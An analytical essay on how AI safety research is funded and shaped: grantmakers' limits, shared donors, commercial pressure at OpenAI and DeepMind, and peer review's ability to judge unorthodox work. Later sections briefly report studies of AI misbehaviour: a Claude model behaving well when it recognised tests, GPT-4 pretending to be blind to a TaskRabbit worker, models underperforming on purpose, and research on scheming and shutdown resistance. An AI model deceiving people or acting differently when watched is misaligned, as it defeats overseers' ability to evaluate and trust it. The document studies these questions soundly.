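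Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of AI safety researchers who did and didn't get a grant. Funders could start one using the applicants who narrowly missed out. The Alignment Project turned down 41 shortlisted proposals. At Manifund's grantmaking.ai, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications and 33 received money, so at least 58 endorsed applications went unfunded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists grants that its recommenders would have made with more money. Comparing these near misses with the winners would need care, since the winners probably had better proposals and some of the others found money elsewhere. *Announcing Trace* describes a database of more than 4,500 grants that tracks who funded whom, which could help identify applicants who found other funding.

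### Grantmakers' time

Coefficient says a lack of staff time is the main thing preventing it from doing more. Manifund estimates that 75 people at Coefficient work on AI safety, so each would have to account for more than $13 million in 2026. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Coefficient, had described the same shortage earlier, but was also surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund.

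A shortage of time favours large grants to familiar groups. Checking a $70 million grant takes longer than checking a $70,000 one, but nowhere near 1,000 times longer. In 2026 Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for Redwood and $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. These may be excellent choices, but we would also expect busy people with a lot of money to give away to make grants like these.

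Coefficient has handed responsibility for some of the small grants to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026. Applying for a BlueDot grant of up to $20,000 takes about 15 minutes, and a decision takes five days on average. These grants suit someone who wants to try a cheap experiment better than a theorist whose work needs years.

More grantmakers might not help unusual ideas much. The outgoing head of the Long-Term Future Fund argues that full-time grantmakers rarely know a subject deeply enough to back ideas that others overlook or consider low-status. They spend little time doing research or building organisations, and they have existing commitments to protect. This favours part-time judges who work in the field, like the fund's own managers, although they are slower and more likely to know the applicants personally.

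### The same few people and fortunes

A researcher whom Coefficient turns down can try another funder, but that funder's money may come from the same person. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, and Tallinn supplied the rest. Both men are backing Lightcone Commons, which uses a similar method to distribute money. Tallinn also gave $675,000 to the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021.

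Funders that share a donor can still make different choices if the donor lets other people decide. A proposal that doesn't interest Coefficient's investigator might appeal to one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders, even if Moskovitz pays in both cases. But some people choose grants for more than one funder. Oliver Habryka helped run the Long-Term Future Fund, started Lightcone Commons and evaluates proposals for it. Hubinger managed grants for the Long-Term Future Fund and was one of the four regrantors who backed Timaeus. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, it sent most of its live applications to Lightcone Commons, where some of the same people could judge them again.

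In a small field, most of the people qualified to judge a project will know whoever proposed it. One reader of the closure announcement accepted that conflicts of interest were inevitable, but pointed out that many grants would go to friends and former colleagues. Knowing applicants can help a grantmaker fund risky work, because someone who has watched a researcher think for years may trust them with an idea that looks foolish on paper. A stranger with the same idea doesn't get that trust. If everyone in the circle shares a mistaken belief, asking a second funder won't correct it.

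The next wave of funding may tie funders more closely to AI companies. Smith reports an estimate that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give nearly $40 billion annually, though only some of it would go to AI safety. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) worries that independent scrutiny of AI companies will come to depend on how highly investors value those companies.

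Existing donors have financial ties to AI companies. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the foundation now called Macroscopic also took part. A stake doesn't necessarily make a donor lenient. Tallinn's funding priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, which could hurt the companies' profits. Coefficient says that by default it will give its shares in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which removes its own financial interest but not its donors'. Astralis goes further and refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

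The OpenAI Foundation has the most direct conflict of interest because it owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund estimates that the foundation will be the second-largest funder of AI safety in 2026. By November, the foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants or a way to apply for one.

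## How do commercial pressures shape AI safety research?

A donor with shares in an AI company can influence safety research from outside. The company has much more control over the researchers it employs, because its managers can tell them what to work on. That control can help or hinder, depending on the research.

### Freedom or direction?

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) uses a mathematical model to work out when a line of research should move from universities to companies. In the model, scientists choose their own projects and methods at universities, while managers choose for them at companies. Scientists value this freedom, so they accept lower pay at a university. The paper cites a study of biologists with several job offers, in which the jobs with more freedom paid substantially less.

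The research has several stages and yields a return only if all of them succeed. At each stage, scientists can do practical work, which might complete the stage, or other work, which can't. They prefer the practical work with probability α. A university pays a basic wage R and gets practical work only with probability α. A company always gets practical work but must pay an extra (1 − α)z, where z is the compensation a scientist wants for doing the less appealing work.

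If practical work by one scientist completes the stage with probability p, and completing it is worth V, the expected gain from hiring the scientist is αpV − R at a university and pV − R − (1 − α)z at a company. The company's gain is higher by (1 − α)(pV − z), so the company is the better place when pV is greater than z.

In an example from Aghion and colleagues, a drug would be worth $10 billion after ten successful stages, but completing the first stage is worth only about $10 million because the other nine will probably not all succeed. A scientist costs $100,000 a year at a university and $200,000 at a company. If α is 80% and p is 3%, then z is $500,000.

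| Stage | Value of completing it | Gain at a university | Gain at a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $10 million | $140,000 | $100,000 |
| Last | $10 billion | $239.9 million | $299.8 million |

A company that takes over too early may also abandon the more basic research. If an idea could lead to an applied project two stages from a payoff or a basic one five stages away, the company may put all its researchers on the applied project, even when the basic one would be worth more if researchers were paid university wages. Aghion, Dewatripont and several other economists later applied the model to mouse genetics in *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* and predicted that company researchers would concentrate on late-stage projects that lead to patents.

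By this reasoning, companies should be good at testing the next model, and universities or nonprofits should be better at early theoretical work on superintelligence. But AI experiments can cost far more than the wages of the people who run them. If each scientist in the example also needed $1 million of computing power a year, the first stage would not be worth funding anywhere, and every stage valuable enough to fund would be better done in a company. The university's lower wages matter only when wages are a large part of the cost, as they are for theorists who need little computing power.

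Companies can also give researchers some freedom, as Bell Labs did, and Aghion and colleagues consider this case in an extension of their model. A bigger problem with applying the basic model to AI safety is that it assumes a company can own an idea and collect what it is worth.

### The safety that customers pay for

Companies have good commercial reasons to prevent some accidents. Customers notice when a chatbot invents a refund policy, and a company that stopped its models from making things up would have a large advantage over its rivals. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that competition encourages this kind of safety research but leads companies to neglect research on rare catastrophes. A lower chance of a disaster that has never happened is hard to sell, especially for a start-up that has to show fast growth.

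Rivals can also use the results of a company's safety research. Suppose a new alignment method costs $10 million to develop and would be worth $4 million to each of five companies. Together they would gain $20 million, but no company would pay for it alone. A company could keep the method secret, but then the other four would go on training less safe models. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes as a remedy, partly because a single insurer could pay for research that benefits all its customers.

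Trout offers suggestive evidence that companies neglect catastrophic risks. In a survey of machine-learning experts, 70% wanted safety research to be prioritized more or much more. Fewer chose "much more" when the examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions. The survey measured what experts want, not how much companies spend.

Market incentives to invest in safety can be too weak even for ordinary accidents. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), one company trains a model and several competing firms, such as travel agencies, pay to use it. Accidents cost the agencies money, so they will pay more for a safer model. But because they bargain over the fee, the provider receives only part of what its safety training is worth to them.

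Suppose the provider keeps half, and has to collect four times as much safety data to make the data twice as useful to the agencies. Tsoy's formulas imply that, with a subscription fee, the provider collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise the industry's total profit, as long as the agencies also do some safety training themselves. The agencies, by contrast, tend to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits, because each wants a safer chatbot than its rivals have.

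A legal minimum for safety would raise spending in this model, though a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so the model can't show how much a company would spend to prevent them.

### Permission to publish

Companies can affect research after it is finished by deciding whether to release it. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff formed an "enormous apparatus" that searched papers and blog posts for unflattering implications, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look. A former researcher there also said that claims about how good AI would be were much easier to get approved than claims about its downsides. Both accounts are anonymous and may come from the same person.

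This kind of review can stop projects before they start. The former employee said it "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on", because nobody wants to spend months on a paper that the company might block. Counting blocked papers would therefore understate the effect of review, just as counting rejected grant proposals leaves out the proposals researchers never wrote.

The evidence about Google DeepMind comes mainly from an April 2025 Financial Times article, which other outlets summarised. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the article drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) mentions a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative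 AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

The embargo seems designed to protect Google's technical secrets, and a safety paper might not count as strategic. But according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said the company had also held back work that showed its own models performing worse than others or exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Safety researchers spend much of their time looking for weaknesses in models, so withholding such work would affect them more than most researchers.

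According to a summary by the blogger Berkowitz, DeepMind replied that the rules help researchers by telling them early what they will be able to publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. Both sides could be right, since a company can publish hundreds of papers and still block the few that would embarrass it. It may also have good reasons to delay a paper, such as one that explains how to get dangerous instructions out of a model already in use.

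A list of the safety projects that a company's managers refused, with their reasons, would be better evidence of commercial influence than a count of the company's safety papers by subject. The count would leave out everything the company blocked or kept for internal use. It also wouldn't show why the company favored some subjects. If a company published 50 papers on making chatbots follow instructions and two on loss of control, commercial pressure might be the reason, but the company may simply have hired people who like practical work.

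### The promise to the Superalignment team

The best-known dispute about resources concerns OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, to be used over four years. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which had about 25 members left.

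Leike, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders (2024), a former researcher at the company, told a US Senate committee that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Neither account shows how much computing power the team received.

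Six anonymous sources familiar with the work of OpenAI's Superalignment team told a Fortune journalist that the team never received close to the 20% of computing power it was promised (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and teams could request more in between. The sources said that executives routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests, and one added that nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%.

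The sources had good reason to stay anonymous, because OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements under which they could lose their shares for criticising the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares and was changing the agreements. The sources may have been bitter about losing their team, but six people agreed on the main point and Leike supported it, which is fairly strong evidence.

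OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn, but it did answer a group of US senators. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Schatz, asked what OpenAI was doing to keep the promise and, if it wasn't, what percentage safety research was getting. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). But OpenAI said the promise had always covered safety work across the whole company, not one team. Altman repeated this in a post that NDTV (2024) reproduced.

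The broader version of the promise is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, in which OpenAI promised the computing power to the effort that the new team was leading. It is also much easier to satisfy, since it might include training ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests, which OpenAI would have done anyway. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept either version without knowing how it divides its computing power.

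OpenAI's promise covered only the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so even if OpenAI had kept it fully, the team might have received a smaller share than the promise suggested. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units in the first year and doubled its capacity every year, giving it 1,500 units over four years. The team would receive 5.3% of that total if it got 20 units every year, but 1.3% if the promise meant 20 units spread over the four years. Kahn's source said the team never learned which OpenAI meant.

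It is also unclear how much of the shortage was due to commercial pressure. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever stopped coming to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its budget. That seems more like office politics than a demand for profits. However, another source said the team had struggled to get computing power from the beginning.

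The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage forced the team to hold back on its more ambitious ideas. A team with a small budget can still run cheap, promising experiments, but it has to give up expensive ones that are unlikely to succeed.

### Who gets the chips?

Safety research competes with both customers and capability research for a company's computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that initially uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% to make models more capable and 5% to make them safer. If safety research needs more, the company can take it from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which delays better models but gives safety researchers more time before those models arrive.

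In Gan's model, once capability research uses more than about 64% of the total computing power, a company loses less by taking computing power from it than from customers, even if customers could use all the chips that capability research would eventually free. One frontier company's 2026 accounts show at least 73% of its spending on computing power going to uses other than serving paying customers, which is above that level. These results depend on guesses about how dangerous the models are and how quickly safety research makes progress. For example, Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe and calculates that giving safety research more of the customers' share, mostly early on, would cut it to 51%.

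Still, the accounts suggest that if a safety team can't get chips, it may well be because the company is using them for its next model. A company with no customers could therefore have the same problem if it were racing to build a more capable system.

### Closing and merging teams

After the resignations, OpenAI moved the remaining Superalignment researchers into its broader research efforts (Goldman, 2024). Critics took this as proof that safety had become a lower priority. Holmes considers the case for the move in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, but grants that the critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work alongside the people building a model can see problems earlier and may find it easier to get them fixed. But a scattered group has no leader to argue for its budget, and its members will find it harder to turn down urgent work on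 the next release.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, explained at the time that they wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models in development and less theoretical work on future ones. That preference is defensible, since testing real models can reveal problems that theorists would miss. Aghion and colleagues' model would also lead us to expect a company to move towards late-stage work of this kind.

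More safety researchers left over the following months. Fortune (2024) listed eight of them that August, including John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. People give up a lot when they resign, so the resignations show that they felt strongly, but people leave for many reasons. Leike went to Anthropic and continued similar work there. Competition between companies can therefore threaten a line of research, but it can also protect it if another company wants the work and can afford the computing power.

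OpenAI has since closed other teams. *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026), an unsigned post on the blog Intelligibberish, reports that OpenAI dissolved its six-person Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. The team's job was to turn safety principles into everyday practice, so its closure is weak evidence about research.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, helped two of the company's researchers win a Nobel Prize in 2024. By July 2026, the company had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors within a year, according to a Financial Times analysis described in PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*. Some of them may have finished the work they set out to do. But if a company can break up a team after a Nobel Prize, a safety team with no prize and no product has no reason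 to expect more stability.

The pressure on DeepMind was commercial. Its Gemini 3.5 Pro model missed three release deadlines in 2026, and employees told Fortune (2026) that the subsequent reorganisation moved power towards Google's headquarters. Fortune (2026) reported in August that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis had given up day-to-day control that month and that several of the company's best-known researchers had left to start their own.

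### What companies make possible

Some safety research is only possible inside a company. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it ran its usual tests for bad behaviour and found none. This result was misleading because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with recognising tests. When they partly suppressed it, the rate of bad behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%.

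*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Anthropic's rival Google DeepMind, gives this account and presents the work as an example to follow. The researchers needed to change the inside of an unreleased model, which no outsider could have done without Anthropic's permission. But Anthropic published a result showing that its own tests had made its model look safer than it was, so approval rules don't block everything unflattering. The researchers can't be certain that the 8% is the true rate, because suppressing the pattern could have had side effects.

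Companies can also support basic research for years. Anthropic's interpretability team was publishing informal reports on unfinished work in May 2023 (*Circuits Updates May 2023*) and was still doing so in June 2026 (*Circuits Updates*). On its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the team says it wants to understand how language models work internally to help plan for safe AI. It asks readers to treat the reports like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

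Much of this work had no obvious product when it began. Anthropic may still benefit, because a reputation for safety helps it recruit researchers and reassure customers. That would make the research commercially useful but no less valuable to others. The researchers also work alongside engineers who know how to run experiments on thousands of chips, and few university departments can afford to hire such engineers.

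High pay brings able people into safety research who might otherwise have worked in finance or advertising, but it also draws researchers away from nonprofits, as METR's founder complained. The field may gain if a company hires a nonprofit researcher and gives them better models to study, but it loses a safety researcher if the company then moves them to urgent product work.

### Why did Google DeepMind change course on interpretability?

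In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up trying to fully understand how neural networks work and would instead seek partial understanding that helps with particular safety problems. This is a useful test of complaints about commercial pressure, because someone who saw only the announcement might conclude that Google had lost patience with basic research.

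The team gives scientific reasons. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking a network's internal activity into pieces that people can label. For months, the team measured progress by how accurately the pieces could reconstruct the original activity. The score improved, but nobody knew how good it had to be before the technique would help with anything. The researchers now think they would have progressed much faster if they had tested the technique on practical tasks.

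Researchers had expected detectors built with sparse autoencoders to cope better with unfamiliar examples than ordinary detectors do, but they mostly didn't. Sparse autoencoders were also poor at removing knowledge from a model, though they did help researchers discover things they hadn't thought to look for, such as a hidden goal. In the work on Sonnet 4.5, the best method was much simpler and used just one pair of contrasting prompts.

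These reasons are specific, and other researchers can check them. The team's new subjects include deception, models that resist being shut down and models that behave differently during tests. These don't look especially profitable, and a team told to help sell Gemini would probably have chosen others. The team also released another set of sparse autoencoders for Google's open models, so it hadn't completely abandoned the technique.

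But the researchers are also impatient, which would suit a company. They want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they are sceptical of long bets with no clear milestones. When they explore something out of curiosity, they aim to stop after two weeks and look for a practical task to test what they found. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Neel Nanda (2025) also argues for tasks that connect to a definite safety goal. Rules like these would make it hard to justify a project that produces no results for three years and then changes the field.

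The team says it is impatient partly because very powerful AI may arrive in two to five years. A nonprofit that expected the same might adopt the same rules. To tell whether the rules come from this expectation or from commercial pressure, we would want to know what the researchers would have done with the same beliefs and results at an organisation that sold nothing.

Anthropic, the closest available comparison, was under similar commercial pressure and still published work on sparse autoencoders in June 2026, so commercial pressure alone doesn't explain DeepMind's decision. Most likely, disappointing experiments changed the researchers' minds, and working in a company made it easier to act on the results. The researchers want more people to take the practical approach, but they don't say that everyone should stop trying to understand networks completely, which they call one bet among several.

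Companies can also make a subject too popular. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided", according to Transformer, and has blamed the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. If Hendrycks is right, DeepMind's retreat corrected an earlier mistake, and it would be wrong to count this move away from basic research as commercial damage.

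### What outsiders lack

Outside researchers can usually send questions to a company's released model and read the answers. That is enough for many experiments, but it doesn't allow them to look inside the model, retrain it or study it before release. They can look inside and retrain open-weight models, which anyone can download, but the results may not apply to the strongest closed models.

Outside safety researchers also have less money for computing than researchers at AI companies. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab began offering outside safety researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for retraining models (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).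 A researcher who used AI at the OpenAI rate would use $50,000 worth in 21 working days.

The comparison is rough. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and its researchers probably waste some of that use because it costs them nothing. The $2,400 also covers AI that helps with research, while the credits pay for experiments on models. Plenty of good research is cheap. But the gap matters more now that AI agents do a lot of the coding and analysis. A company researcher can try ten versions of an idea overnight, while an outsider with $50,000 has to pick two to pay for and will probably pick safer ones.

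Credits can also influence which subjects people study. Thinking Machines releases open-weight models, and its grants are for safety research on such models, so a researcher with a better idea about closed models would need funding from someone else. The suggested projects include safeguards that survive retraining and ways of estimating the worst harm someone could do with a downloaded model. These problems are important, and applicants can propose others. But the company would also benefit if they were solved, because the main objection to open-weight models is that users can remove the safeguards.

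More credits wouldn't help with experiments that need a closed model's internals. For those, a company would have to let outsiders work on its own systems, under rules that protect its secrets, and publish their findings without its approval. Otherwise outside researchers would need approval from the same communications staff as employees do, and would have less influence over that staff.

### Can a company insulate its researchers?

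Several companies have tried to protect their mission from investors and customers. At OpenAI, a nonprofit board controlled the company and used its legal power to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman came back within days, and several of the directors who had fired him stepped down. Despite its legal power, the board couldn't run an AI company without its employees, who could easily have taken jobs elsewhere.

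Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares. According to a Fortune report on the documents Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, its seven co-founders hold, through a joint company, a special share that gives them 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Public shareholders will have almost no control, so they couldn't force Anthropic to close its interpretability team, even if they thought it was a waste of money.

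This arrangement protects the company's leaders better than it protects its researchers. If the founders decide that a safety project has to wait until after the next release, neither shareholders nor the rules for electing directors will stop them. The trust could choose directors who would object, but boards rarely decide which team gets chips in a given month. The company can also amend the trust's power, although it has no end date, and the founders lose their special vote once fewer than three of them have remained in the joint company for 90 days.

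The trust can't remove competition for resources either. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and its own use. Anthropic also says that demand has historically exceeded supply, so safety researchers use chips that others in the company want. A fixed minimum of computing power for safety research would protect it more directly than any voting rule, as long as the company defined what counted as safety research and published the figures. OpenAI's promise came with neither a definition nor published figures.

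In June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence Inc. with two colleagues. They planned to release no products until they had built a safe superintelligence, and said this would insulate their work from short-term commercial pressures. By April 2025, investors valued the company at $32 billion.

Having no customers frees Safe Superintelligence from one source of commercial pressure, but it still has investors, who presumably expect to be repaid one day, and rivals, who could build superintelligence first or hire its staff. Daniel Gross, one of its co-founders, left for Meta in mid-2025. The company may also change its plan to release nothing until it has built superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, co-founder Ilya Sutskever said it might release something earlier, partly because people need to see powerful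 AI to understand it.

Safe Superintelligence had published almost nothing about its research by then, and without products it didn't have to show its work to customers either. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether its researchers were using their freedom to attempt the kind of risky safety work that other companies neglect or spending nearly all their computing power on making AI more capable.

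## What does quality control protect against, and can it judge unorthodox work?

Safe Superintelligence's researchers don't have to please reviewers or customers, but this also means outsiders can't catch their mistakes. Defenders of review think that catching mistakes is worth losing an occasional good idea. They argue that most unconventional ideas fail, that the people behind them are overconfident, that funders can't recognise exceptional researchers in advance, and that AI safety researchers get little feedback on whether their work has succeeded. All four claims are plausible and are good reasons for somebody to check unorthodox work, but they don't show that reviewers can tell which unorthodox work is good.

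### The argument for filtering

A failed AI safety project can do harm by appearing to succeed, because a company may then trust a dangerous system. Nearly everyone agrees that most unconventional ideas fail, and the usual defense of pursuing them is that a few big successes can make up for the failures. That defense works if the worst a project can do is produce nothing, so it is weaker in AI safety.

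Suppose a new alignment method has a 5% chance of working, which would bring a benefit of 100, and a 20% chance of seeming to work when it doesn't, which would do harm of 30. The project's expected value is (0.05 × 100) − (0.20 × 30) = −1, so it isn't worth funding. If reviewers of the finished work catch four out of five false successes, the expected harm falls from 6 to 1.2 and the project's expected value rises to 3.8. Even if they also reject a fifth of the real successes, it is 2.8. Careful checking of results can therefore make it sensible to fund riskier proposals.

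Reviewers would see many overconfident applicants even if researchers were right on average. Suppose 100 researchers consider an idea that has a 5% chance of working, and their estimates average 5% but range from 1% to 30%. The few near 30% are the most likely to apply for money. A reviewer who knows this can lower the estimate to 5% and still support the project if a success would be valuable enough. But some applicants are confident because they know something the reviewers don't. A funder could learn whose confidence to trust by asking applicants to write down predictions and checking them later.

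Some evidence suggests that funders struggle to recognise exceptional people. *Factors influencing the scientific performance of Momentum grant holders* covers 117 research groups whose leaders won grants from a Hungarian programme. Reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with the winners' later publications. This supports spreading money among many people at least as much as it supports strict panels.

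Review by independent experts is most needed in fields like alignment, where researchers have no decisive test of their methods. It is also least reliable in those fields, because reviewers can't easily improve if they never find out which of their past judgements were right.

### Do higher-scoring grants turn out better?

The best evidence for grant review comes from *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015), which compared review scores with later results for more than 130,000 NIH grants. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations. Better scores still predicted better results after controlling for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, institution and career stage, so the scores reflected more than the applicant's credentials.

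In another large study, reviewers did little better than chance. *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment* covers 6,873 grants from NIH's heart, lung and blood institute. Wang gives the accuracy of the reviewers' rankings as 0.52, which means that a grant that produced a paper in the most-cited tenth would be ranked above one that didn't 52% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The grants did well as a group, with 22% of their papers reaching the top tenth. Review panels may have contributed to that, but so may the money and the kind of scientist who applies to NIH.

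*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) helps reconcile the two results. It reanalyzed Li and Agha's data, keeping only the 102,740 grants that scored in the best 20% of applications, where NIH makes most of its close decisions. Within that group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

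That 1% matters more than it seems. Each percentile point worse was associated with 9.6 fewer citations on average. Ten points would mean 96 fewer, a large difference when half of the grants had fewer than 128 citations in total. An applicant can reasonably feel that the result is a lottery, but an agency with thousands of grants could still lose many citations by ignoring the scores. Some of the difference may have nothing to do with reviewers' insight, however. Fang and colleagues point out that later papers tend to collect more citations, and that later applicants needed better scores to win grants.

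When a US stimulus law gave the heart institute extra money, the institute funded 165 proposals it would otherwise have rejected. Wang reports that Danthi and colleagues compared these with 458 that were funded normally and found no clear difference in citations per million dollars. This suggests that the institute normally rejected many proposals as good as some it funded, though a study of this size could miss a modest difference.

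Another panel might also have chosen differently. In the Australian study cited earlier, Graves and colleagues repeatedly redrew the reviewers for 2,705 applications. Only 9% were funded every time, although 23% had been funded in reality. Discussion doesn't reliably help. Wang describes a study in which two panels scored the same 65 proposals, and their scores agreed no better after discussion than the simple averages had before it. The two NeurIPS committees disagreed in much the same way over finished papers.

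### Why studies of winners mislead

Lindner and Nakamura (2015) argue in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* that studying only funded projects cannot properly test peer review. Both worked at NIH's review centre, so they had an interest in defending it, but their statistical point is sound. NIH funded 17.4% of the 39,337 applications they examined, and 97% of those funded had scores in the best 30%, so a study of funded projects compares good scores with slightly better ones.

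A test for choosing trainee pilots illustrates the problem. Its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with passing the course among all applicants, but only 0.18 among the 13% who scored highest. The test was most useful for screening out the weakest candidates, which a study limited to the top 13% would have missed.

The same thing must have happened to some extent in Fang and colleagues' data, where the correlation between scores and citations was about 0.09. The standard correction for a restricted range would raise this to about 0.19, which is still weak. But that correction assumes scores are equally informative at every level, and reviewers are probably better at spotting serious flaws than at ranking good proposals. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can separate very strong applications from the rest.

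NIH's staff also choose which lower-scoring applications to rescue. They funded fewer than one in 32 of those between the 35th and 40th percentiles, and presumably picked the ones that looked best. They then negotiated changes, so a funded project could be better than the one the reviewers had scored. If these projects did well, that would be little evidence that the rejected ones would have done well too. The selection and the changes also weaken the comparison of the 165 rescued heart grants with ordinary winners.

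For a funder deciding between the 12th and the 15th percentile, the relevant correlations are the weak ones among winners, which suggest that the funder is close to guessing. They don't show that the funder could abolish review, because they leave out the bad proposals that review stopped. They also leave out any unorthodox proposal at the 60th percentile, which NIH almost certainly didn't fund. Wang cites Guthrie and colleagues' review of 105 studies, which found that grant review is at best a weak predictor of later performance, and that its clearest effect is a bias against innovative work.

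### A warning from research on apes

A close-knit group of researchers can fool itself, so a field takes a risk if it relies on its own members to judge unorthodox work, even if outside reviewers judge that work poorly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that people don't want it to have, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

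Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their child and taught her 132 signs. When Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which seemed to show that she could combine words to describe something new. The psychologist Herb Terrace began a similar project and hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for chimpanzees in the wild. He then recorded and analysed all of Nim's exchanges with his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. In his famous 16-sign "sentence", Nim was just asking for an orange over and over. Funding for the whole field disappeared after Terrace published.

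Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, see similar dangers in research on scheming. A small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of the papers, and they belonged to a community that already expected very powerful AI soon. As far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main papers had passed formal peer review.

They also object to particular results. In one story, OpenAI's GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker hired through the website TaskRabbit would solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In one study, models gave more wrong answers after researchers told them to hide dangerous knowledge. The researchers presented this as a warning that models might deliberately underperform in tests, but it could simply show that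 models follow instructions.

Summerfield and colleagues want clearer hypotheses and proper control conditions in research on scheming, though they don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. Their demands are hard to dispute for studies that measure how often models misbehave, but some studies have a different aim. A researcher who wants to disprove a company's claim that its model always follows the rules needs only one real violation, and an elaborate scenario is a reasonable way to look for it. Readers often forget that such a violation doesn't show how often the model would do the same in ordinary use.

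Their complaint about describing models in mental terms, such as "pretending" or "knowing", is weaker. It is hard to define deception without saying what the deceiver believes. Too much caution has also misled scientists before. Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are* describes how researchers' fear of treating animals like people helped lead them to deny that animals had complex thought. Later work found it in crows, octopuses and honey bees.

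The ape studies also reflect poorly on peer review. The Gardners published their early results in *Science* in 1969, so reviewers at a leading journal had seen them. Terrace exposed the problem because he was an insider who had kept detailed records and was willing to report that his own project had failed. As with cold fusion and Schön, checking the data revealed more than reading the paper.

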